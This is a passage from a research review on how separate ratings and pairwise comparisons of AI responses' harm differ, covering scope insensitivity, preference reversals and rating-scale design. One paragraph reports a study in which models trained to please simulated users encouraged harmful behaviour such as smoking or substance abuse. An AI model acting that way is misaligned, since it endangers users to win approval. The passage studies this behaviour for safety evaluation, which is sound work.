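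In one of the studies, which concerned children with cancer, participants who saw a single project rated it 87 if it would treat three identified children and 80 if it would treat one, a difference of 7 points. Other participants saw the same project beside a rival that would treat three unidentified children. They rated the first project 5 points above the rival when it would treat three children and 23 points below when it would treat one, so the gap shifted by 28 points.

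The same calculation on Erlandsson's averages for all ten studies gives a loss of about 4.5 points in separate evaluation and 15 points in joint evaluation. The loss was larger in joint evaluation in every study, though two of the comparisons are harder to interpret because the number of patients in need also changed. This is strong evidence that comparison increases scope sensitivity when the numbers of patients are small.

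People who saw only one project still responded to the number of patients. In nine of the ten studies, their average rating was higher for the version with more patients. A difference of 4.5 points is easy to miss in a small experiment, which may explain why some studies found no effect.

The proportion of patients a project would treat influenced ratings far more than the number. Among participants who saw only one project, those who read that it would treat all six patients in need rated it at 79, while those who read that it would treat six out of 100 rated it at 44. A project that would treat four out of four got 73. When participants saw the four-out-of-four and six-out-of-100 projects together, they still rated the first higher, but by 16 points instead of 29. When forced to choose, slightly more than half picked the project that would treat six.

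Annotators could make a similar mistake about harm. Suppose the 300 people in Response A are a whole village, and the 3,000 in Response B are a small part of a city. "Everyone in the village" sounds dreadful and is easy to judge without a comparison, so an annotator who sees the responses separately could rate the harm in A as more serious, even if neither response contains a lie. Erlandsson's results suggest that seeing both together would weaken this tendency but not remove it.

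Erlandsson acknowledges that the differences in number were small and the decisions hypothetical. People can picture four patients or six, but it is less clear that they picture 300 people differently from 3,000. Comparison might therefore be more useful for large numbers, or both numbers might just seem big to annotators.

### Injury and fraud

The strongest evidence on kinds of harm comes from an experiment by Sunstein and colleagues on punitive damages, the sums a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment on top of compensation. The researchers expected normalization, the habit of judging a case against others of its own kind, to distort these awards. A shocking fraud and a shocking injury can then receive similar punishments, even if people think injuries are generally worse than frauds. Comparing the two cases directly should make the punishments reflect that difference.

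The participants were 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas. The experiment had three pairs of legal cases, each pairing a physical injury with a financial loss. In one pair, the first case involved a child who went to hospital after a childproof safety cap failed, and the second involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. The researchers kept the other facts similar. The defendant was always a large company with profits of around $150 million a year, and the victim had already received $500,000 in compensation.

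Each participant judged one pair in three steps:

1. They read one of the two cases and set a punishment for it. Two thirds answered in dollars, and the rest used a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe punishment).
2. They read the other case and said whether that company deserved more punishment than the first, less, or the same.
3. They set a punishment for the second case in the same way as for the first.

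Some people read the injury case first and others read it after a financial one, so the researchers could compare awards for the same case with and without a comparison. The median award for personal injury, averaged over the three cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury first and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial harm. The median rose in all three cases. The median award for financial harm didn't change significantly in any case.

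The ratings changed in the same way, as did the same participants' answers about three pairs of public causes, each pairing a threat to human health with a threat to the environment. Comparison significantly increased the difference between the two kinds of harm on both scales, for both legal cases and public causes (p < .001 each time).

The ratings alone could reflect a difference in what "severe" means for fraud and for injury, just as "large" means different things for eagles and cabins. A dollar is worth the same in every case, so the higher dollar awards suggest that comparison changed how much punishment people wanted, and not only how they used the scale.

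Sunstein and colleagues point to earlier research that may explain why the awards for injury rose while those for fraud hardly fell. In that research, two things seemed more different when people compared the more important one with the less important one than the other way round. The award for an injury judged after a fraud would then rise more than the award for a fraud judged after an injury would fall. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, found something similar with donations, where seeing two appeals together raised the perceived benefit of the cause that people ranked as more important.

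If the same holds for annotators, the size of the difference they report could depend on whether they are asked "How much worse is B than A?" or "How much milder is A than B?"

### How far the jury experiment reaches

The experiment varied the kind of harm, not the number of people harmed. Normalization should distort separate judgments only when the kinds of harm differ, so it gives no reason to expect a reversal for the pesticide pair, where both responses could cause the same illness.

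Nor did the researchers compare milder and more serious injuries. On that question, separate judgments seem to do fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues report that a simple formula predicted the punitive awards in 28 injury scenarios from an earlier study quite accurately:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor turns a wish to punish into a sum of money, and it varies widely from person to person. The formula includes severity, so the awards in that study reflected how badly the victims were hurt. Majumder and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which empathy depended on how much pain each member of a group felt but not on the group's size.

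A plausible reason for the difference is that everyone has experienced pain and illness and can compare an injury with them, but few people have a similar sense of numbers of victims. Even an annotator who sees only one response can probably tell permanent kidney damage from a day of vomiting.

Comparison could still help people distinguish degrees of severity. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) found that people who see a case on its own tend to rate it near the middle of the scale, so mild and serious cases get more similar ratings. They considered this a modest source of error, far less important than the difficulty of turning a judgment into dollars. Comparison therefore probably does more to improve judgments of how many people are harmed than of how badly each one is harmed.

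### The right order and the right proportion

Suppose harm A endangers 300 people and harm B endangers 3,000. An annotator who rates A at 5.0 and B at 5.1 has ordered them correctly by number of victims, but has hardly responded to the extra 2,700 people. A pairwise choice is no more informative, because the same annotator would also pick B if it endangered only 301 people.

One way to measure proportion is to assume, as in the invented rule for the pesticide pair, that judged harm grows with the number of people raised to a power a. Two judgments are then enough to estimate it:

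a = log(ratio of the judgments) / log(ratio of the numbers)

If a is 1, ten times as many victims seem ten times as bad. If a is 0, the number makes no difference. Any value above 0 gives the right order. Applying the formula to the experiments on numbers produces a wide range:

| Experiment | Mode | Ratio of numbers | Ratio of answers | a | How much worse 3,000 victims would seem than 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
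| Payments to protect birds | Separate | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1.05 times |
| Donations to sick children, free to split | Joint | 7 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 1.3 times |
| Donations to sick children, forced choice | Joint | 7 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 2.7 times |
| Budget divided between four women and six men | Joint | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.63 | 4.3 times |
| Donations to polar bears | Joint | 2 | Almost 2 | Almost 1 | Almost 10 times |

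The last column is only an illustration, since it extrapolates from small differences to a tenfold one. The experiments also measured different things. In the forced choice, the ratio mainly reflects how many students picked each appeal, and sympathy for a single child made them less likely to pick the larger number. The comparison between women and men comes from one of Erlandsson's studies, in which people divided money almost evenly when the numbers were equal, so the uneven split when they differed is probably a response to the numbers.

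All four results from joint evaluation are higher than the one from separate evaluation, but they vary too much to predict what annotators would do. Comparison can make people's responses nearly proportional, as with the polar bears, or leave them far short of proportional.

Even if a developer only wants a ranking, it matters how many times worse people think the larger harm is, because Response A also includes a lie. Someone who sees 3,000 victims as 1.3 times as bad as 300 could easily decide that the lie outweighs the difference, while someone who sees them as ten times as bad almost certainly would not.

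The jury experiment can't test this, because nobody knows how much worse the injuries were than the frauds. If people believe that physical injury is worse, comparison moved the awards in the right direction, but $2.25 million may still be the wrong amount.

### Whatever else differs

Erlandsson's studies contain a warning for supporters of comparison. Number was not the only thing that gained weight when people saw two projects together. Participants who saw one project gave nearly the same average rating whether it would treat six patients now or six patients in a year (73 and 70). Seen side by side, the immediate project led by 24 points. Age and kinship also gained weight in the way participants divided money between projects. Forced choices brought out such preferences most strongly:

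| First project against second | Chose the first when numbers were equal | Chose the first when it treated two fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients now, patients in a year | 99% | 80% |
| Relatives, strangers | 86% | 70% |
| Children, adults | 89% | 60% |
| Americans, Poles (American participants) | 85% | 47% |
| Women, men | 78% | 31% |
| Identified children, unidentified children | 73% | 13% |

In every row, fewer people chose the first project when it treated fewer patients, so the number of patients affected their choices. But most participants would still rather treat four patients now than six in a year, and one relative rather than three strangers.

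A developer might reasonably want annotators to weigh some of these considerations, but nationality is harder to defend. If annotators compare harmful advice the way these participants compared medical projects, they could judge a response that endangers people in their own country to be worse than one that endangers as many people abroad. Separate ratings of the projects showed no such preference for people in one's own country.

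The result for women and men is the most problematic for pairwise labels. When participants could divide money between the two projects, 63 of 75 split it evenly. When others had to choose, 78% picked the women. Erlandsson had suggested that anyone who found the projects equally attractive use a random number generator, and if many had done so, the result should have been close to 50%. Erlandsson's explanation is that people most want to express a preference they can justify. Equal treatment is the easiest to justify, and when the task rules it out, they choose the next easiest.

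A reward model trained on those choices would learn a preference that most people wouldn't express if they could declare a tie. The evidence that comparison makes people give more weight to the number of victims still stands, but a developer can't assume that this number decided a particular choice.

### A test with annotators

An experiment on AI responses could answer this question if it varied the number of victims, the severity of the harm and the evaluation mode separately. Researchers could write versions of the pesticide advice that endanger 30, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 people, cause either a day of vomiting or permanent kidney damage, and either include the lie or leave it out. They would also vary something irrelevant, such as response length. One group of annotators would rate a single response from 0 to 100. A second would see two responses together and rate each on that same scale,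 as in Hsee's hiring study, which also kept the scale fixed. A third would pick the more harmful of two. Pairing the versions at random, and telling annotators so, would make it harder for them to guess which difference the researchers cared about.

The first view would gain strong support if the second group's ratings rose more steeply with the number of victims than the first group's did, while the influence of length grew little or not at all. If the influence of length grew as much as that of the number, comparison would simply be magnifying differences. If the number affected only the forced choices, as with the seven children, the response scale would explain the effect. If separate ratings already rose just as steeply, developers could stop worrying that annotators who see one response overlook how many people it harms.

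The researchers would look for a reversal like the one in the pesticide example among pairs in which the lie accompanies the smaller number. Annotators would have to rate A higher in separate evaluation and B higher in joint evaluation, by margins too large to be due to chance.

None of this would measure well how many times worse one response is than another, because a scale that stops at 100 has no room for a response ten times as harmful as one rated 50. A fourth group could estimate that ratio directly. We should interpret their answers carefully, since Lemli and Landy found that asking people to balance lives against suffering numerically led them to give lives more weight.

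To detect a 4.5-point difference four times out of five, the test would need about 480 annotators for each version that people see alone, assuming ratings vary about as much as Erlandsson's did (a standard deviation of roughly 25 points). Each annotator could give only one rating, because they could compare any later response with the first. Working annotators may rate hundreds of responses, which could make their ratings respond to the number of victims even without a second response on the screen. Researchers should therefore also repeat the test with people who have already done a full day's labelling.

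## Can a better scale make separate ratings sensitive to magnitude?

Annotators who see one response at a time could overlook the number of victims for two reasons. They may need a second response for comparison, in which case only joint evaluation will help. Or they may not know what counts as a large number, which a developer could tell them without showing a second response. Two experiments support the second explanation, though they measured opinions of a university applicant and the price of a CD player rather than judgments of harm.

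### Telling people the range

In the first experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to imagine working in a university admissions office. Each student read about one foreign applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam, and rated her potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Her score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. The students also received different information about the exam:

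| What students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

With no information, students rated the highest score only 0.7 points above the lowest, a gap that could be due to chance. When they knew the range, the gap grew to 5.3 points, and they rated every score significantly differently from every other. Knowing the average helped them tell good scores from bad ones, but not 1,300 from 1,400. Similarly, annotators who know only that a typical harmful response affects 20 people might rate 300 and 3,000 victims alike, since both are far above average.

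The second experiment tested whether such information can remove a preference reversal. Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for CD players. One player held 5 CDs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 CDs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst).

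| | Better sound (5 CDs) | Larger capacity (20 CDs) |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, students saw both players | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, students saw one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, students saw both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, students saw one player | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, the reversal disappeared, and those who saw one player gave almost the same prices as those who saw both. A modest gain in evaluability was enough to produce this change. On the four-point scale from the hiring study, knowing the range raised their average evaluability rating for distortion from 1.98 to 2.53, which was still below the rating for capacity, which stayed at about 3.2.

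Supporters of comparison can rightly reply that the best and worst figures are themselves comparison cases, so these students weren't really judging in isolation. But this also suggests that giving such figures in the instructions could partly replace showing a second response. It would also give every annotator the same reference points, whereas in pairwise comparison the reference point changes with each pair.

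Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked separate groups how much they would pay to reduce a risk of death. People who saw no visual aid didn't offer significantly more for a larger reduction, but people who saw any of three visual aids did. Their offers were consistent with paying in proportion to the reduction when the aid was a logarithmic scale or an array of 25,000 dots, but not when it was a linear scale. But researchers who later used dots to explain the risk of cardiac arrest found no sensitivity to the size of the reduction.

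### Why the range of harm is hard to state

Unlike an exam score, the number of people a harmful response could affect has no natural maximum short of everyone alive. This alone doesn't rule out giving annotators a useful reference range. Hsee told students the range of distortion for most players on the market, not the worst distortion imaginable. A developer could likewise tell annotators how many people the responses in a dataset usually put at risk.

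The greater difficulty is the wide range of harms. The worst CD player had six times the distortion of the best, while one harmful response might affect a single person and another a million. If annotators spread a million victims evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, they would give 300 victims a score of 0.003 and 3,000 victims a score of 0.03. If the scale stopped at 10,000 victims, those scores would be 0.3 and 3, but annotators would have to give 10,000 victims and a million the same score. A developer who later extended the scale would also have to lower the scores of harms already rated.

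If the instructions don't state a range, annotators will probably supply their own. An article from the British Academy describes research suggesting that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have observed. In a country unused to mass deaths, such as the UK, a medium-sized disaster should therefore seem more shocking than it would where mass deaths are common, but people should be worse at telling larger disasters apart. If this is right, annotators in different countries could rate the same harm differently even if they hold the same values.

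### What PluriHarms measured

In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues anchored the two ends of the scale with questions about the weather and about trafficking children. These questions differ in the kind of harm, and neither mentions a number of victims, so participants learn what sort of request deserves 100 but not how many victims would count as a lot.

The researchers didn't design the prompts to vary in the number of victims either. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, from level 0 (harmless) to level 1 (clearly harmful). To raise the level, it could make a request more specific, hint at content that breaks the rules, or describe something that more people would consider wrong. In one series about guns, the version at level 0.9 is a question about buying them in bulk and selling them for profit, and the version at level 1 is a request for a step-by-step guide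 to smuggling them. The researchers then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle levels.

Participants rated each prompt assuming that the AI would answer it helpfully and accurately. The researchers looked for features that predicted the ratings, including the level of each prompt, 16 types of harmful action, 7 types of harmful effect and 39 categories of values. Ratings were higher for prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower for those involving psychological harm, social harm or cultural diversity. The researchers concluded that people give more weight to immediate and tangible dangers than to abstract or institutional ones.

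None of these features recorded how many people a prompt could affect. The features in the researchers' final model explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The number of people could explain some of the rest, but the study can't show whether it does.

The scale also leaves little room for very large harms. As a check, participants rated three clearly harmful prompts from another dataset, including one that asked which American skyscrapers would be easy to destroy with a car bomb. The three prompts averaged 92. If the skyscraper prompt scored close to that average, a request that endangered a million people could score at most about eight points more.

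### One band for every death

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, used a more detailed scale for harmful requests that combine text with an image. They had an AI judge, GPT-4o, score the harm that could follow if someone carried out the request:

| Score | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1–3 | Minor and reversible |
| 4–6 | Irreversible, with long-term effects, but not fatal |
| 7–10 | Fatal, life-threatening or a major disaster |

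The scale separates injuries from deaths but has no criteria for choosing between a 7 and a 10. A request that could kill one person and one that could destroy a city belong in the same band, so the judge has to decide whether to score them differently. This affects many of the dataset's 3,801 items, since 30.8% fall in the top band.

GPT-4o's severity levels matched those of human annotators 93.9% of the time. But this agreement was about the level of harm, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o and the annotators would distinguish one death from thousands.

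GPT-4o also scored the responses of 17 models from 0 to 10, but it gave practical instructions higher scores when the steps were more specific and easier to carry out, regardless of how dangerous the original question was. To check these scores against human judgments, the researchers converted them into rankings and compared pairs of responses, because they were concerned about bias in absolute scores.

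When large harms share the top of a scale, their scores can be too close to separate them or keep them in the right order. Suppose annotators score one death as 8 and 10,000 deaths as 9.5, with each tenfold increase in deaths adding 0.375 points. If the pesticide killed everyone who drank it, the 300 deaths in Response A would score 8.9 and the 3,000 in Response B would score 9.3. Annotators limited to whole numbers would give both a 9. If they could use decimals and added half a point for the lie to the inspector, Response A would score 9.4, higher than Response B.

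Averages can be even more misleading. Suppose a developer tests two AI assistants on ten requests each. The first gives nine harmless answers and one that kills 10,000 people, for an average rating of 0.95. The second gives eight harmless answers and two that kill one person each, for an average of 1.6. The second assistant looks worse, although its answers killed two people and the first assistant's killed 10,000.

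Treating these scores as amounts of harm gives an exponent of about 0.02, the same as for the payments to protect birds. But people in the bird study could have offered more, whereas annotators who thought 10,000 deaths were 10,000 times as bad as one couldn't express that on this scale.

### Steps that each mean ten times as many

A developer could instead make each step mean ten times as many victims. The score is then the number of digits in the victim count, so 300 people score 3 and 3,000 people score 4. Since the world's population has ten digits, a scale from 0 to 10 covers everyone alive.

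| People killed | Score on the compressed scale | Score with tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 300 | 8.9 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1 million | 10 (the limit) | 7 |
| 1 billion | 10 (the limit) | 10 |

A response will rarely state the exact number of victims, but annotators using this scale would only have to estimate it to within a factor of ten or so. They would also find it much harder to overlook the number, because the instructions explicitly require an estimate.

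Averages can still mislead, however. The assistant that killed 10,000 people would now average 0.5, correctly scoring worse than the one that killed two, which would average 0.2. But an assistant with six answers that each killed one person would average 0.6 and look worse than either. The developer could convert the scores back into numbers of people before adding them up, but then rating a harm one step too high or too low would change its contribution tenfold. The developer could also avoid averaging. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), an analysis of nearly 1,500 AI incidents, treats severity levels from 1 to 5 as ordered groups and counts the ratings in each, without assuming that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

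An average can hide differences at the top of a scale. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause various levels of harm within five years. The scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and its upper levels covered increasingly wide ranges. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million.

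Two of the risks, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers, had the same average severity of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference might not be real, but if it is, the average alone would not show it. Asking for the probability of each level avoids this problem, but it still misses differences within a wide level. For example, 300 and 3,000 deaths would both count as severe.

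Another drawback is that tenfold steps measure only the number of people, so nine deaths would score 1 and 3,000 upset stomachs would score 4. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) asks judges to score a harm's severity and the number of people it could affect on separate scales, each from 1 to 5. But its scale for the number of people runs from "a small number" to the majority of society, so both pesticide responses would probably score near 1 on it. A developer could keep the two scales and use tenfold steps for the number of people, but would then need a rule for combining the two scores.

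It is also hard to match levels across different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues defined each level for deaths, financial losses and harms such as damage to democracy, but they acknowledge that the definitions might not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below their reference level of a 10% chance of catastrophe. Matching the lie in Response A to a number of victims raises the same problem.

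An annotator who reads "3,000 people" and enters a 4 is counting digits rather than judging how bad the harm is. The ratings depend on the number of people because the developer wrote that into the scale, so they are not evidence that annotators think the number should matter.

### A scale with no top

A developer who wants to learn what annotators think could give them a single reference case and set no upper limit on the scores. Researchers used this method in a 1977 survey of 60,000 American adults, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics published in full in 1985. They told people to score the theft of a parked bicycle at 10, a crime twice as serious at 20, and so on. Each person rated 25 of 204 crimes. The researchers combined the answers into one scale, on which a crime with double the score is twice as serious.

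Some of the crimes differed only in the number of people harmed, and two pairs concerned a factory that knowingly polluted a city's water. The scores in Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime* give a rough idea of how much people's judgments depended on the number of victims:

| Crime and outcome | One victim | 20 victims | Exponent a | How much worse 3,000 victims would seem than 300 |
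|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pollutes water, victims fall ill | 6.9 | 19.7 | 0.35 | 2.2 times |
| Factory pollutes water, victims die | 19.9 | 39.1 | 0.23 | 1.7 times |
| Bomb in a public building, victims die | 43.9 | 72.1 | 0.17 | 1.5 times |
| Bomb in a public building, victims are injured | 33.0 | 30.5 | −0.03 | 0.9 times |

(The ill and injured victims didn't need medical treatment. As before, the last column extrapolates well beyond the numbers that people judged.)

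The water pollution results are the closest evidence here to the pesticide case. Participants gave clearly higher scores when more people fell ill or died, but the scores grew much more slowly than the number of victims. Participants could have scored 20 deaths 20 times as high as one death, so the limits of the scale can't explain the slower growth.

The exponents may understate people's sensitivity to the number of people harmed, because part of each score reflects the act itself. Planting a bomb scored 24.5 even when nobody was hurt. If that is subtracted from both scores, the score for 20 deaths is about 2.5 times the score for one, which is still far from 20 times.

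The bomb that injured 20 people scored lower than the bomb that injured one person. The researchers suggest that people who rated one version might not have seen the other. If so, a clear reference case and an unlimited scale weren't enough to put the two harms in the right order, and joint evaluation might have helped. The bicycle theft gave everyone the same starting point, but they couldn't use it to judge how many injuries to expect from a bomb.

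Each person rated many crimes, so this was not pure separate evaluation. Every questionnaire also included the bomb that killed 20 people as a practice item, which people might have used as an informal top of the scale.

The two kinds of reference point therefore need different treatment. A developer can state the usual range to help annotators judge a number, and leave more room on the scale so that large harms don't pile up at one end. But if annotators still think 20 deaths are only twice as bad as one, a better scale won't change that opinion, though it will record it more accurately.

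## How often the two formats disagree in annotation data

Even with a better rating scale, a developer needs to know how often ratings would conflict with comparisons of the same responses. The choice of format matters a great deal for training if the two often put clearly different harms in opposite orders, but hardly at all if they conflict only when two responses are about equally harmful. The most direct evidence concerns the overall quality of AI responses. Studies of harm have mostly checked people's choices against a model's scores, not against other people's ratings.

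### Ties and reversals

In an early direct test, Bansal and colleagues had 13 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate single responses from 1 to 7, while another 13 looked at pairs and either chose the better response or called the two equal. Both groups judged the responses in the same 500 pairs for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item, then compared the order implied by the ratings with the choices.

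| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, but choices favoured one response | 27.5% |
| Choices tied, but ratings favoured one response | 17.5% |
| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of the pairs. The paper's summary reports about 60% disagreement, but in three quarters of those cases only one format gave a tie. The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is 34% of the pairs where both gave a winner. If the formats were unrelated, that share would be about half.

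Reversals matter more than ties for training. When the two formats rank the same two responses in opposite orders, a reward model trained on comparisons and one trained on ratings learn opposite preferences, whereas a tie just gives a model little information about which response is better.

Some of the ties may come from rounding. When the researchers measured how well annotators agreed, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5, hiding a real difference. People also vary in how readily they call a tie. When experts compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across experts.

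AI judges produce even more ties when they rate. Bansal and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 42,000 comparisons. Its ratings tied in 57% of them, and in 9% its ratings and pairwise choices favored opposite responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges cluster their scores near the top of the scale. Two of the judges gave even the rejected responses in the test pairs an average score between 7 and 8 on a 1-to-10 scale.

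Ties can also make a judge's comparisons inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (2025), which examined AI judges of general quality, found cases where a judge called A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. These cases made up most of the inconsistencies among the judges' comparisons. In direct comparisons, the judges also sometimes picked the response they had scored lower.

### How much of this is ordinary disagreement

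Annotators also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement on this measure was 62.7%.

Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63% agreement between the two formats. Ratings matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. Both figures are low, since two unrelated sets of answers with as many ties as the two formats had would show about 56% agreement.

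The format may still have made a difference. The format test compared the combined answers of three people on each side, which should be steadier than one person's answers. If ratings and choices measured the same thing, we would expect them to agree somewhat more than 63% of the time. But format can't have caused all of the 60% disagreement, and the study doesn't show how much it caused.

Noise in the ratings alone could produce many reversals. One person's rating differed by an average of 1.08 points from the mean of three others, so a one-point gap between two responses might mean little. The reversed pairs also had closer ratings than the pairs on which the formats agreed.

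*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI judges' inconsistency and their disagreement with people both depend on how close the two responses are. The comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency therefore often matter least for getting the overall ranking right.

That is reassuring if the two responses are close because they are nearly the same. But the pesticide responses are close because the number of victims makes one worse and the lie makes the other worse. A developer who dismissed every close pair as noise would also dismiss the pairs where a preference reversal is most likely.

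The direction of the reversals would help separate the two explanations. Random errors should favour each kind of response about equally often. Under Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, the response that wins in joint evaluation should usually be better on the attribute that is hard to judge alone. Bansal and colleagues' table can't show the direction, because it sorts responses only by whether they came first or second.

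The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups sometimes looked for different things. In one example, people who compared the responses favoured a dense one and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions. But different people did each task, so personal taste could also explain the difference.

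### Changing the view without changing the scale

Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate both responses in a pair from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these ratings put the responses in a different order than when they were rated separately. The scale was the same, so this looks like evidence that seeing responses together rather than separately affects how people rate them. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see a pair.

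No second group rated the responses one at a time. If one had, its order might also have differed from the first group's in about half of the comparisons, just from noise and ties. So although the 58% shows that ratings given in pairs can't simply replace ratings given singly, it doesn't show that seeing the responses in pairs caused the difference.

The two formats agree much more closely in the opposite arrangement, in which people rate and then compare with both responses in view. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. For 93.4% of the strongest preferences, the ratings differed by three or four points on the five-point scale. Only 7.4% of all pairs had different ratings but no overall preference.

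Together with Lemli and Landy's experiment on cancer programmes, this suggests that choices and ratings rarely conflict much when people see the same things, although neither test measured harm. The annotators had also just given their ratings, so they may have chosen the response they had rated higher to be consistent.

### When a format tests its own models

Disagreement between labels can affect which model a developer thinks is better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from the same language model. On 553 new instructions, people compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over picking a response at random.

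| How people judged the responses | Gain with the model trained on ratings | Gain with the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| They chose the better of two | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| They rated each response | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each format favoured the model trained on the same format, but the evidence is stronger for pairwise comparison than for rating. People who chose between responses gave the choice-trained model a lead of almost six points. People who rated responses gave the rating-trained model a lead of 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

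Even so, a developer who trains a model on comparisons and tests it only with comparisons could overestimate the improvement. In this experiment, the gain from training on comparisons was more than twice as large when measured by comparisons as when measured by ratings. Similarly, a model trained on separate ratings of harm might learn not to advise people to lie and pass a safety test that also uses separate ratings, yet still endanger too many people.

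### Checking a model's scores against people's choices

Recent work on harm shows more agreement, at least when two items are far apart in risk. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the risk of images, requests and responses from 0 to 100. Five people then compared 600 pairs, picking the riskier item or calling a tie.

| Gap between the model's scores | People agreed with the order | People called a tie | People picked the other item |
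|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

People who picked a winner almost always agreed with the model when the gap was at least 50 points, but only 55% of the time when it was under five, which is barely better than chance. As in the quality data, ties explain much of the disagreement over close pairs.

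The score reflects how clearly an item is unsafe, not how severe the harm could be. The researchers built the training levels for requests and responses from the verdicts of three AI judges. All three judges called the items in the lowest level safe and those in the highest level unsafe, and they disagreed on the items in between. An item that could harm one person can therefore score as high as one that could harm thousands. If all three judges called both pesticide responses unsafe, both would be in the top level.

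*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) measured the severity of household hazards that a robot might cause, such as wiping a hot stove burner. Two AI models scored 41 kinds of hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the hazards into four levels by average score. Three of the researchers' colleagues then compared 30 pairs of hazards. Their majority choice matched the order of the levels in 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%), though with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 98%. When GPT-5.2 compared every pair of hazards from different levels, it matched the order 84% of the time.

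All of those pairs had two different levels, so the check left out pairs with the same level, where disagreement is most likely. The number of victims also can't vary much in accidents in one home.

*HarDBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will help finish harmful drafts, comes closer to ordinary annotation. People saw two responses to the same prompt and picked the more harmful one. Their pick matched an automatic harm score in 95.6% of cases. This suggests that scores and choices usually rank responses by harm in the same order. But because a model produced the scores, the result doesn't show how often people's own separate ratings would match their choices.

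### Agreeing on the order but not the level

An AI judge can rank harms in the same order as people do and still score them too low. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with 150 responses from models they had trained to please simulated users. In two of the three settings, a high score meant the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as smoking or substance abuse. In the third, it meant the model echoed the user's political views.

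The three researchers rated the responses themselves, without seeing the judge's scores. They then compared each person, and the judge, with the average of two people:

| Measure of agreement | AI judge | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Order and level | 0.786 | 0.807 |

The judge did as well as a person at ranking responses by harm, but slightly worse when how high or low its ratings were also counted. On average, it rated the responses in the two advice settings as less harmful than people did. The gap is small, but the researchers use the judge only to track changes in harm, not to measure how harmful a response is.

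Other results suggest that the gap isn't universal. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an AI grader's harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were about as close to the average of four people's scores as one person's scores were to the average of the other three. However, a four-point scale leaves less room for disagreement about level.

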